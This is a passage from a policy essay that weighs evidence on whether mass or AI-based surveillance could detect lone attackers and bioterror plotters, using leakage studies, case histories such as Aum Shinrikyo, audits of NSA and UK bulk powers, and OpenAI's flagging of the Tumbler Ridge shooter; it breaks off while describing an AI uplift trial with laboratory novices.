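Who receives a lone attacker's leaks depends partly on ideology. In a 2016 study of lone-actor terrorists by the British defence institute RUSI, 45 per cent of the leakage from religiously inspired attackers went to friends or family, compared with 18 per cent for right-wing attackers. Of the right-wing attackers' leakage, 41 per cent appeared on the internet, in extremist forums or on their own social media pages. Scanning public posts would therefore catch a larger share of leaks from right-wing attackers, while reports from relatives would be more useful for finding religiously inspired ones.

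"Lone" also overstates how isolated these people are. *Bombing Alone* found that lone attackers regularly had observable dealings with a wider movement, pressure group or terrorist organisation. *Scattered Attacks* adds that many have direct personal ties to radical networks or once took part in radical movements, and that their attacks cluster in time and place. Police who watch those networks may come across some future lone attackers without monitoring the rest of the population.

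The newest collection of cases goes further and treats being alone as a matter of degree. *Affiliation Instead of Loneness* (2025), from the American research organisation CNA, covers 319 non-Islamist domestic terrorists. Its scale has three dimensions: how independently the offender initiated, planned and prepared the attack, whether anyone gave personal instruction or guidance, and how far an ideological grievance was the motive. CNA nevertheless notes that the literature considers lone actors harder to catch than members of groups, because an individual leaves fewer traces. Both observations can be true, since someone may spend years among extremists without telling any of them about his preparations.

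Officials sometimes receive the warning too. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* recounts that people had referred a young man to government prevention programmes three times before he attacked a children's dance class in Southport, England, in 2024 and killed three girls. He had a history of violence and alarming behaviour online. On the four tests, his behaviour was visible and the lead time was long, but the programmes did not recognise an imminent attack and nobody intercepted him, so more cameras might only have led to another referral.

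### The same behaviour in everybody else

Most studies of terrorists include only terrorists, so they can't measure how distinguishable terrorists are from other people. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared 125 lone attackers with 2,108 members of the public in Britain, the United States and Western Europe. The attackers had all planned their attacks in the United States, Europe or Australia between 1990 and 2015. For each attacker, three coders independently recorded which of more than 200 behaviours and experiences were present, using court records, news reports and similar material. They settled disagreements by going back to the sources, giving court transcripts more weight than opinion blogs.

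Members of the public answered equivalent questions in an anonymous online survey. About 23 per cent said they had known of somebody else's grievances, and almost as many had known of somebody's extremist ideology. Nearly 8 per cent had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence. Of the 706 respondents who answered more sensitive questions about themselves, 12.8 per cent had expressed a desire to hurt others, 19.6 per cent had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda and 3.3 per cent had access to a stockpile of weapons. The respondents were paid volunteers aged 18 to 50, so these rates may not hold for all adults. If they do, a country of 50 million adults would contain about 11 million people who could report an acquaintance's extremist views and nearly four million who had witnessed a threat.

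The attackers were more likely than the public to have criminal convictions, a diagnosed mental disorder or recent unemployment, and almost every sign of contact with extremism was more common among them. Members of the public were more likely to report bereavement, money troubles and being treated with disrespect. Clemmow and colleagues conclude that no single factor predicts violent extremism.

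If 86.5 per cent of plotters display a typical signature and 12.8 per cent of everyone else does, a person who displays it is almost seven times as likely to be a plotter as a person chosen at random. These percentages come from different questions, so they serve only as an illustration. If one person in a million is plotting, about seven in every million people flagged are plotters. To reach Bostrom's ratio of a hundred innocent people to each plotter, a flagged person would have to be about ten thousand times as likely to be a plotter as a person chosen at random.

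Five independent signatures of that strength would be enough, because together they would improve the odds by a factor of about 14,000. But a system that required all five would miss 52 per cent of plotters. Real signatures also tend to occur together. A person who holds extremist views probably reads extremist propaganda too, so the second observation adds little to the first.

Hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. In *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026) applied an 18-item checklist of warning signs to the man who carried out the deadliest attack on Jews in American history, and found 13 of them (72 per cent). But they already knew what he had done, which showed them which remarks deserved attention. A fair test would have coders apply the checklist to the same kinds of records for hundreds of angry men, most of whom never attacked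 anyone, without knowing which of them had.

John Wyman, who led the FBI unit behind the lone-offender study, told UPI (2019) that there was no single demographic profile and no checklist or scoresheet that could determine whether a person was a threat. Being male was the one characteristic all the offenders shared, and it excludes only about half the population.

### How long attackers prepare

The evidence on warning time is more encouraging for monitoring than the evidence on whether attackers can be told apart from other people. In *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (2018), Schuurman and colleagues coded 198 variables about how 55 lone attackers in Europe and North America behaved before their attacks. Most were poor at keeping their plans secure, and they generally leaked their motives and capabilities months or even years beforehand. Gill's review of the field, *Lone-actor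 terrorism*, also says that attacks are rarely sudden, but that this may be changing.

Righetti needed a more specific number, the share of would-be bioterrorists who keep working for a given time. He drew partly on Rose Hadshar's judgments, based on public accounts, of how long plots in two sets had lasted. One set contains 13 plots since the Second World War involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other contains 14 lone-wolf plots since 2001, mostly with explosives. Righetti also used a survey of biosecurity experts. As a check, he looked at how long people persist with diets, new year's resolutions and online courses, but the table leaves out these comparisons.

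| Share still active after | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plots with unconventional weapons | 46% | 38% | 23% | 8% |
| Lone-wolf plots | 67% | 33% | 7% | 7% |
| Experts' median estimate | 50% | 20% | 8% | not given |
| Righetti's estimate | 32% | 16% | 8% | 4% |

He estimates that, of people who have already put in one month of effort, about a third reach three months and 8 per cent reach a year. The number roughly halves each time the duration doubles. His 90 per cent range for those who last a year is 2 to 30 per cent. The evidence supports a range that wide, because the 23 per cent in the first row represents three plots and the 8 per cent represents one. His report also gives the survey result for those reaching three months as about 35 per cent in the main text and 50 per cent in an appendix.

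The case figures are minimums because arrests ended many of the plots. A man arrested in his fourth month might have carried on for two years. The curve therefore reflects both how quickly plotters give up and how quickly the police already catch them, which matter differently for monitoring.

Among plotters who reach one month on Righetti's curve, the 8 per cent who last at least a year account for about half of the total time spent plotting up to the end of the second year. A watcher who looked at a random moment would therefore be about as likely to find one of them as one of the other 92 per cent. They are also the people most likely to succeed in a laboratory.

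Case collections probably overstate how long plots usually last. A two-year plot has many more chances to be noticed than one abandoned after five weeks, so long plots are more likely to be recorded. Righetti sees a reason why the records could instead understate the length of plots involving biological weapons. Research he cites found that lone attackers who are more autonomous plan for longer and seek more destructive weapons.

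One study Righetti cites appears to contradict the curve. Smith and colleagues found that lone terrorists in the United States went an average of 1,900 days, more than five years, between their first preparatory act and their arrest, and that 80 per cent went more than a year. But the arrest may come long after the first attack. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", sent bombs for more than 15 years, and a few cases like his would raise the average considerably. Righetti adds that it is unclear how much illegal activity the lone terrorists carried out during that time. For members of terrorist groups the average was 370 days, which suggests that groups attract attention sooner.

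As with the shopkeeper's arson, much of this time would be of little use to someone monitoring the population. Three cases of biological and toxin attacks show in more detail when the useful signs appeared and what people did about them.

### The salad bars of Oregon

In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune in rural Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars in the nearby town of The Dalles with salmonella. They made 751 people ill, though nobody died. The poisonings were a trial run for a plan by the commune's leaders to keep local voters at home during the county elections that November.

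Outsiders could see the commune's motive. It had been in open conflict with the county over land use, and before the election it bused in homeless people and tried to register them to vote. There was also a specific warning weeks before the main poisonings began in September. In late August, two county commissioners fell ill after drinking water that commune members gave them on a visit, and one needed hospital treatment. Some residents suspected the commune, but nobody connected the commissioners' illness to a larger plan in time to prevent it.

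Doctors and health officials noticed the outbreak quickly, but finding its cause took a year. State and federal investigators interviewed patients and restaurant workers and concluded that food handlers had probably spread the infection by accident. They knew about the political dispute but thought deliberate contamination unlikely, partly because nobody had claimed responsibility and they had no earlier attack of this kind to compare it with. In early 1985, a congressman publicly accused the commune without proof. In September 1985, Rajneesh fell out with his deputy, Ma Anand Sheela, and accused her group of the poisonings. Police then searched the commune and found a matching strain in its medical laboratory.

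A camera in that laboratory might have recorded the preparations, but a clinic has good reasons to keep bacteria, and the footage would have looked like ordinary laboratory work. The plotters' conversations would probably have been clearer evidence, because about a dozen people took part and they had to discuss which places to contaminate and why. A system that listened to everyone could have picked up many of these discussions. The police had no such system and learned of the plot only when its leaders quarrelled.

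### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly alarmed people over more than five years and still carried out its most famous attack. It had hundreds of millions of dollars and tens of thousands of followers, including trained scientists. According to *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that Aum must start the coming apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. The cult sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a machine for causing earthquakes.

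In November 1989, Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented families opposed to the cult, along with his wife and infant son. Police found an Aum badge in the family's home but treated the case as a disappearance. Kallenborn and Ackerman place the cult's turn to violence after its defeat in the February 1990 parliamentary election, but the murders happened three months before that election.

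In the summer of 1993, residents of a Tokyo neighbourhood complained about a foul smell from an Aum building, where members of the cult were trying to spread anthrax. Local officials asked to inspect the building, but the cult refused, and the officials collected samples outside. Years later, scientists tested one of the stored samples and identified a harmless strain of the anthrax bacterium. Neither the residents nor the officials knew at the time what had been released.

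On 27 June 1994 the Aum cult released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people. An eighth victim died years later. The police suspected a local man who had reported the poisoning and whose wife was in a coma. In July people living near Aum's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji complained of fumes. Forensic scientists then found sarin residues in soil from the area, and the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported this on 1 January 1995. The police eventually planned large raids for 22 March. The cult learned of the raids in advance and attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

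The Tokyo subway attack came more than five years after the Sakamoto murders, almost nine months after the Matsumoto attack and 11 weeks after the newspaper report. Neighbours, officials, journalists and forensic scientists had all noticed something. But separate regional police forces handled separate incidents, and they were wary of acting against Aum Shinrikyo because it had legal status as a religion. When the police finally prepared to act, their plans leaked, which probably brought the attack forward.

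A defender of the High-tech Panopticon could fairly reply that Aum survived because nobody could see inside its buildings, and that compulsory cameras would have settled whether the police had grounds to enter. Footage of members making a nerve agent would have been much harder to explain away than a smell. But this reply supports only a system whose operators are willing to act against a wealthy religious organisation with lawyers. Weaker monitoring of the population, such as scanning messages and purchases, would have sent more clues to police forces that already had several they had not pursued.

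Aum's own failures protected people before 1995. Righetti, citing Danzig and colleagues' history of the cult, notes that Aum failed several times to produce biological agents before it gave up and made sarin. The authorities did not stop any of those attempts. If the 1993 release had contained a dangerous, contagious agent, the first sign would have been the complaints about the smell, which would have come too late for anyone to prevent the harm.

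### A ricin plot in Cologne

In June 2018 German police arrested a Tunisian supporter of the Islamic State at his flat in Cologne, where he had made a small amount of ricin, a poison found in castor beans, but had not used it. Prosecutors said he had begun ordering supplies in mid-May, including castor beans from online sellers. He eventually bought more than 3,000 beans. A court later sentenced him to ten years in prison.

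The sellers, payment companies and delivery firms could all see the castor bean orders. Gardeners buy castor beans too, but few need thousands, so the purchase was easier to pick out than an angry post would be. The buyer had also tried to travel to Syria and was in contact with Islamic State supporters online. According to press reports, a foreign intelligence service noticed the orders and alerted the Germans. The arrest counts as a success for population monitoring only if that service was scanning purchases in general, and the accounts leave it unclear whether it was doing so or was already watching him.

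The police arrested him less than a month after the first orders, soon enough to stop him using the poison but not to stop him making it. Ricin does not spread from person to person, so they could end the danger by seizing the stock. He also bought his materials by the thousand where others could see them, and a better-informed plotter might have revealed less.

Two other plotters also failed to carry out a ricin attack. Kamel Bourgass, a militant linked to al-Qaeda, tried to make the poison in Britain in the early 2000s. In 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor linked to a branch of the Islamic State who was carrying castor-bean mash.

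### Ambition and capability

These cases illustrate Kallenborn and Ackerman's conclusion that terrorists who want to destroy civilisation or humanity have had far more ambition than capability. Both authors think terrorism could theoretically cause harm on that scale but is extremely unlikely to, at least in the near to medium term. Even money and numbers do not guarantee that capability. At its height, the Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and governed and could tax more people than live in New York City, yet it managed only crude chlorine bombs and low-grade mustard gas.

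Most attempts fail much earlier, before the attacker has a weapon. Righetti cites a University of Maryland database of 581 attempts by non-state actors to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They obtained one in 263 cases, or 45 per cent. Individuals who sought biological agents obtained them in 10 of 48 cases. Righetti suspects that successes are overrepresented in the database because failed attempts are harder to observe. Simple methods have killed more people. The gunman who attacked a nightclub in Orlando in 2016 killed 49 people, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI attributed to a government scientist.

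Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity. For now, a group could cause such harm much more easily than an individual could, but a group needs an ideology its members can share. They consider three ideologies the most plausible. The first is the belief, held by Aum, that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can follow. The second is the view, held by some extreme environmentalists, that humanity should be removed for the sake of other species. The third is a strict form of negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters most. It could in principle lead someone to end all life, although they know of no violent group that has adopted it.

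A group's ideology can also affect its choice of weapon. RISE, a radical environmental group, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small group of its own people, so it needed a method that would leave the planet habitable. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that police and intelligence agencies can use such motives to decide which groups to assess first. That would mean closely watching a limited number of movements, and Aum would have been on almost any list of them.

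A group must recruit members, persuade them and keep them loyal, and each of these activities creates people who could reveal its plans. Both the Oregon commune and Aum left more signs than a careful individual would have. If technology one day lets one person do what now takes a team, the signs that come from working in a group would disappear. The records contain almost no comparable cases. Schuurman and colleagues found that most lone attackers were careless about security, but most were also not very lethal, and carelessness may be part of the reason. A person patient enough to complete a long laboratory project alone might also be better at keeping quiet about it. The higher leakage rates would then overstate how much monitoring could be expected to pick up, although the longer preparation would allow more time for detection.

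## Audits of surveillance programmes and of how plots were found

Most lone attackers let somebody see their anger, but far fewer reveal a plan. Collecting data on everyone might uncover plans that friends and relatives miss. Several governments have collected data on a very large scale, and reviewers have checked the results. Many of these reviews followed Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, when he was a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA) and revealed how much data it gathered. Some reviewers found no attack that a programme had stopped, while others called a similar-sounding programme vital. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the reviewers examined different programmes and counted different things.

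### Who noticed first

Researchers who trace foiled plots back to the first clue have mostly found that it came from a person who noticed something. *Building on Clues* (Strom et al., 2010) used public sources to examine 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009, including some that were carried out. Observations by police officers or members of the public exposed more than 80 per cent of the foiled plots. Tips from the public and informants accounted for about 40 per cent. Police discovered almost one in five foiled plots by accident while investigating a crime that seemed unrelated. Lone plotters were nearly twice as likely as groups to carry out their attacks, perhaps because they gave observers less to notice.

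In *The Plots that Failed* (2011), Erik Dahl studied 176 failed or thwarted plots against American targets over 25 years. He concluded that specific information about a plot, often from an informant or a tip to the police, did more to stop attacks than broad analysis of scattered data.

In *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (2014), Bergen, Sterman and colleagues at the think tank New America listed 225 people whom American prosecutors had charged with terrorism offences, or who had died before being charged, since the attacks of 11 September 2001. All were linked to or inspired by al-Qaeda or similar groups. The researchers used court records and news reports to establish how each investigation began.

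| How the investigation began | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tip from family or local community | 40 | 17.8% |
| Informant | 36 | 16.0% |
| Report of suspicious activity from somebody else | 19 | 8.4% |
| Intelligence from the CIA, FBI or others, without the NSA | 18 | 8.0% |
| Routine policing | 12 | 5.3% |
| The extremist publicised his own activity | 9 | 4.0% |
| NSA surveillance of foreigners abroad (Section 702) | 10 | 4.4% |
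| NSA telephone records (Section 215) | 4 | 1.8% |
| NSA surveillance, legal authority unknown | 3 | 1.3% |
| Nobody stopped the plot before a violent incident | 12 | 5.3% |
| Unclear | 62 | 27.6% |

Tips and informants together account for 42 per cent of the people, close to the figure from Strom and colleagues. This agreement provides less support than it seems to, because both studies cover jihadist plots in the United States between 2001 and 2009 and must share many cases. The findings are also uncertain because 62 investigations are classed as "unclear". If the NSA had secretly started all of them, its share would rise from under 8 per cent to 35 per cent. Bergen and colleagues acknowledge that agencies have sometimes concealed the NSA's part in a case, but think it unlikely that officials would hide major successes while publicly defending the programmes.

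Counts like these attribute each discovery to whoever noticed first. If a sister calls the police in March about a brother whom software would have flagged in April, she gets the credit and the software looks useless even though it works. The counts therefore cannot show how many plots a surveillance system could find by itself, but they are better at showing how much it would add to the sources police already have. Among the 225 people, the clearest room for improvement is the 12 whose plots nobody stopped in time, although the list omits plotters whom nobody ever identified.

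### Telephone records of almost everyone

The NSA programme that came closest to population monitoring was the collection of American telephone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Telephone companies gave the agency the numbers, dates and times of nearly all calls, but not what people said. The NSA kept the records for five years. An analyst began with a "seed", a number the agency had reason to link to terrorism, and traced the numbers in contact with it, then the contacts of those contacts. In 2012 analysts searched from about 300 seeds. This method would not find a plotter who had no connection to a known suspect.

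In June 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency's programmes had helped prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events in over 20 countries. When a Senate committee asked him that October how often the telephone records had been decisive, he endorsed his deputy's much smaller count. According to Bergen and colleagues, the deputy had cited only one case, that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who sent $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab. The four people in the table's Section 215 row are Moalin and three associates, none of whom planned an attack.

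Officials had also argued that the database saved time. The NSA gave the FBI a San Diego telephone number in October 2007, but the FBI did not start investigating Moalin and listening to his calls until December. Whatever caused the delay, the database did not speed up the one case that the government used to justify it.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) then examined the programme with access to classified briefings and documents. Its chairman described the board to a congressional committee as an independent agency that ensures counterterrorism efforts are balanced with privacy and civil liberties (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). In its report of 23 January 2014, the board said it knew of no threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It found that the records had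 mainly provided extra leads about people investigators already knew, or helped show that a foreign plot had no American connection. The board recommended ending the programme. Free Government Information, a website about public access to government documents, lists dissents by two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook.

A review group appointed by President Obama reached much the same conclusion in December 2013. It said the records had not been essential to preventing attacks and that investigators could readily have obtained the information through ordinary court orders. Geoffrey Stone, a law professor in the group, said they had looked for any big attack that the records had stopped and found none.

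The government had every incentive to show that the programme had worked, but two panels with access to secret information could not find a success. This is strong evidence against the programme but weaker evidence against using telephone data in general, because the programme's searches started from known suspects. Such searches will mostly find people whom an ordinary investigation of those suspects would also find.

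### Objections to counting criminal cases

In *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report*, Wittes (2014) argues that Bergen and colleagues' list, made up mostly of American defendants, misses the NSA's main work. The NSA is a foreign intelligence agency, and Section 702 forbids it to target Americans. Its best operations might disrupt a plot overseas and never lead to an American trial. Wittes also notes that the 225 people were involved in only 105 separate incidents, 24 of which happened before 2006, when the law first allowed the telephone programme in the form under review.

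These objections are strongest for Section 702, where the study probably understates what the NSA achieved. They are a weaker defence of the telephone records programme, which covered calls inside the United States and so should have helped with domestic plots if with any. Counting incidents instead of people makes that programme's record slightly worse, since Moalin's case is one of 105 incidents.

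Wittes also objects to judging surveillance by how investigations began, because information can be useful long after investigators have identified a suspect. He gives the example of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, after which running the bombers' telephone numbers through a database could have shown whether they had accomplices who were still active. That use has value, but the argument for monitoring everyone is that it would expose plotters whom nobody suspects, and the way to test that is to look at how investigations began. A database that helps only after somebody has supplied a name would be of little use against an unknown person working alone.

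### Messages to and from foreigners

Under Section 702, the NSA collects the communications of particular foreigners it reasonably believes are outside the United States. It also picks up messages from Americans in contact with them, and the FBI can search the stored material for an American's name or address. The programme is very large, but it is not population monitoring because it starts with chosen targets.

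Reviewers have judged Section 702 much more favourably than the telephone records programme. Stone called the difference in value between the two "night and day". Lawfare, a national security publication, reports that when PCLOB reviewed Section 702 in 2023, the majority of its members found it valuable. They cited an NSA figure that 59 per cent of articles in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary that officials prepare for the president, drew on Section 702 material in 2022. But the majority also recommended that the government develop a fuller method for showing how well the programme worked.

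The figure measures how often officials use the material, not how many attacks the programme prevented. An article about a foreign government's trade policy counts as much as one about a bomb plot. The board had more trouble finding evidence that searches about Americans were useful. According to passages of the 2023 report quoted by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the FBI "struggled" to give examples of these searches' unique value in criminal investigations. FBI staff had also broken the rules in tens of thousands of searches related to civil unrest, during a reporting period that ended in December 2021.

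A further PCLOB report in April 2026, limited to what had changed since 2023, was more favourable. Staff concluded that Section 702 still provided significant intelligence and that reforms had improved compliance. By then, almost two-thirds of the President's Daily Brief contained Section 702 material. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, welcomed the findings, including that searches about Americans had helped officials thwart several threats to life and infrastructure.

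The report also warned that hesitation might explain the fall in FBI searches and could let threats go unnoticed. However, Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) explains that the board normally has five members and needs three to conduct oversight business. It had only one when it issued the report, just before Congress was due to vote on renewing the programme. The examples of thwarted threats may well be sound, but fewer independent people had checked them than in 2014 or 2023.

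### Britain's bulk powers

The most favourable audit is *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (Anderson, 2016), by Britain's then independent reviewer of terrorism legislation. It examined four "bulk" powers that Parliament was debating. Bulk powers let the intelligence agencies gather large amounts of data, much of it about people of no interest to them.

- **Bulk interception** collects communications, mainly those of people overseas, which GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, then filters.
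- **Bulk acquisition** obtains records of who contacted whom, and when, from communications companies.
- **Bulk personal datasets** are large collections of information about individuals.
- **Bulk equipment interference** means hacking into devices on a large scale. The agencies had not yet used this power.

Anderson tested the claim, made by earlier reviewers with security clearance, that the powers worked. He and a small team, which included technical, investigative and legal experts, examined about 60 case studies, questioned some 85 intelligence officials and compared the officials' accounts with intelligence reports written at the time. He also asked the agencies for internal documents that might damage their case, and they supplied these unredacted. For each success, the team considered whether a less intrusive method, such as a warrant against one person or a human source, would have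 achieved the same result.

He judged each power by whether it had made a "significant contribution" to identifying a threat, understanding it or acting against it. He rejected a stricter test because intelligence officers nearly always combine several sources and can seldom credit one power with the whole result. By this standard, he found a proven case for the first three powers and a "distinct (though not yet proven)" case for bulk equipment interference. He concluded that in the great majority of the case studies, other methods could not have replaced the bulk power.

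Some of Anderson's examples are impressive. After attacks in France, GCHQ used bulk interception to sort through about 1,600 leads, any of which might have pointed to another attack. After a kidnapping in Afghanistan, it located the hostages within 72 hours and learned from the content of intercepted messages that their lives were in immediate danger. Anderson thought it highly likely that at least one hostage would otherwise have died before a rescue. GCHQ also told him that, of the cyber-attacks on Britain that the agencies detected in the first half of 2016, they found 95 per cent only through bulk interception data.

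The scale of use helps to explain why Anderson and PCLOB came to such different conclusions about communications records. MI5, the domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to look at bulk acquisition data in 2015, far more than the roughly 300 seeds the NSA used in 2012. Anderson thought the American findings had little relevance to the British power because it differed so much from the American one.

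Still, the agencies chose the case studies, and it is easier to show that a power made a "significant contribution" than that an attack would have happened without it. Anderson himself says that a few success stories cannot establish a power's overall value. His team read frank internal documents and found them largely positive, which makes deliberate exaggeration less likely. But he could not calculate a success rate, because the agencies had made little attempt to measure how often bulk interception failed. Managers told him that an analyst whose search produced nothing would keep searching until something worked.

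SURVEILLE, an EU-funded research project without access to secret files, had reached a less favourable view. It gave mass electronic surveillance only medium marks for usability and rated traditional methods more highly. Anderson gave this little weight because the project admitted that its judgements about secret capabilities were "educated guesswork". Outside researchers cannot see the successes, though even reviewers with secret access see mainly the cases that agencies show them.

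### Finding a stranger in the data

Most of Anderson's examples begin with a known lead, such as a kidnapping, an attack or a suspicious address. Population monitoring would have to find a plotter without one. *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (US National Research Council, 2008) distinguishes searches that start from a suspect from searches that look for suspicious patterns in everybody's data. It concludes that identifying terrorists automatically, by data mining or any other known method, is neither feasible nor desirable.

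The committee accepted that companies use pattern searches successfully to detect consumer fraud. Card companies see many frauds and can learn their patterns, but terrorism is so rare that analysts know little about which patterns indicate it. The committee warned that pattern searches for terrorists would therefore produce huge numbers of false leads. It based this warning on its judgement of what the techniques of 2008 could do, not on a trial of a particular programme.

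Anderson describes one counterexample, in which GCHQ analysed patterns of behaviour and identified members of an Islamist extremist cell whom, he says, it would not otherwise have discovered. He says this averted a very real threat of a mass-casualty attack, but he could not publish the details. Outsiders therefore cannot check the case, though Anderson had demanded proof and seen classified evidence. The two findings may be compatible, because analysts might recognise a cell that behaves like earlier cells but would have no earlier example to guide them to the first person who tried something new.

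In a June 2015 strategy paper, MI5 praised bulk personal datasets for their breadth but said they provided "little or no insight into the mind-set or intent of an individual". A travel record, for example, can show that someone was in a city but not why they went. To learn why, investigators usually need the person's own words.

### A flagged account in Tumbler Ridge

AI companies now use software to scan what users type to their chatbots. Employees review some of the conversations it flags, and the company decides whether to tell the police. Like a DNA supplier that screens orders, the company checks only its own customers. But a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, so this is close to population monitoring by a private business. None of the earlier audits covered a comparable practice.

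The best-documented case of a company flagging a user before an attack is that of Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and brother at home, then five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school, before shooting herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), systems that scan for misuse had detected the account. Radio Big Boy's *OpenAI Didn't Contact Police About Mass Shooter's Chatbot Conversations* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that her conversations included violent scenarios and discussion of gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees knew of them.

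OpenAI told the police nothing before the attack. Its rule was to refer users only if they posed an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026) reports that the company said it had not identified credible or imminent planning. Employees contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the shooting. According to court documents described in CityNews' *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026), the FBI told investigators on 15 February that OpenAI had found two accounts it believed were the shooter's, and the RCMP applied on 6 March for an order to obtain material from both.

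The provincial government has sued OpenAI. According to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, the government alleges that the company's human reviewers had advised notifying the RCMP, and that following this advice could have prevented the killings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the authorities when the company banned the first account.

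By 26 February 2026, OpenAI was saying that under its new rules it would have sent the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). In September the office of Canada's AI minister said that OpenAI was in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre, had undertaken a review of past cases and had strengthened its process for assessing threats. The office thought it too early to call these steps sufficient, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute was still reviewing the company's practices, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*.

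An independent account of what OpenAI saw may take longer. The province's privacy commissioner asked for information in February, opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce documents in September. On 30 October the commissioner's office said OpenAI was challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

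On the four tests, the shooter's behaviour was visible, software flagged it as dangerous enough for human review, and there were still months in which to act. The process failed when OpenAI decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold for calling the police. Banning her account did not keep her off ChatGPT, because she used a second one.

Nobody can know whether a call in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The police might have removed weapons or arranged treatment, or they might have closed the file after speaking to a teenager who denied everything. Three referrals to prevention programmes did not stop the later attack in Southport. A single case also cannot show what share of flagged users become violent, or how many attacks earlier referrals have prevented.

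### What carries over to an AI that watches everyone

The programmes in these audits were much weaker than the High-tech Panopticon. The American telephone database did not include the content of calls, Section 702 covers selected foreigners, and human analysts had to decide what to search for in Britain's bulk data. Anderson expected encryption to make bulk interception gradually less useful outside cyber-defence, a problem that the Panopticon would avoid. The poor results for telephone records therefore show the limits of that programme and others like it, but not of a system that sees and hears everything and has software to interpret it.

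AI also weakens part of the National Research Council's argument. Its committee had in mind software that needs past examples to learn statistical patterns. A language model can detect a written plan for a kind of attack that nobody has attempted before. OpenAI's software flagged the future shooter's conversations among an enormous number of others, but the number of harmless users it flagged matters just as much. Anderson expected his findings to become outdated. By 2015 MI5 had already identified machine learning as a promising way to use its data, and his only recommendation was to set up a panel of independent experts to advise on the effects of changing technology.

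Delays and poor decisions after detection are more likely to persist. The FBI took two months to act on a telephone number, and OpenAI had a rule that kept a warning inside the company. Bergen and colleagues argue that failures to understand and share information have hampered American counterterrorism officials more than a shortage of it. Before the 11 September attacks, for example, officials knew that two of the hijackers were in the United States. AI could help by connecting different agencies' records and putting urgent cases first. But somebody would still have to decide how much evidence justifies a visit or an arrest, and OpenAI's main response to Tumbler Ridge was to change its own threshold for acting.

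The favourable evidence is just as hard to extend. The successes in Anderson's review mostly show that stored data can help once investigators have a lead, but someone planning a biological attack alone may give them none. People who know that software reads everything may also write less down. The audits contain almost no evidence on biological weapons. The British government's published case for bulk powers included an example about their proliferation, but the example concerned bulk equipment interference, the power the agencies had never used.

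A direct test would be more informative than extrapolating from any of these results. A government could ask volunteers to act out harmless imitations of a plot among thousands of people going about ordinary work, without telling the system's operators who the volunteers were. It could then measure how many volunteers the system detected, how many other people it wrongly flagged, and how long an officer took to reach the right address.

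## Experiments on AI help for biological attacks, and checks on purchases

Many past plots were discovered because they took months or involved other people. AI could make plots harder to detect by shortening the work and by providing knowledge that a plotter would otherwise have to seek from an acquaintance. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory, but AI could help someone succeed without helping them go unnoticed. Anyone who wants to build a virus usually needs synthetic DNA, and buying it may expose them however much a chatbot has taught them.

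### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Of these people, 77 chosen at random could use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without their usual safety filters. The staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

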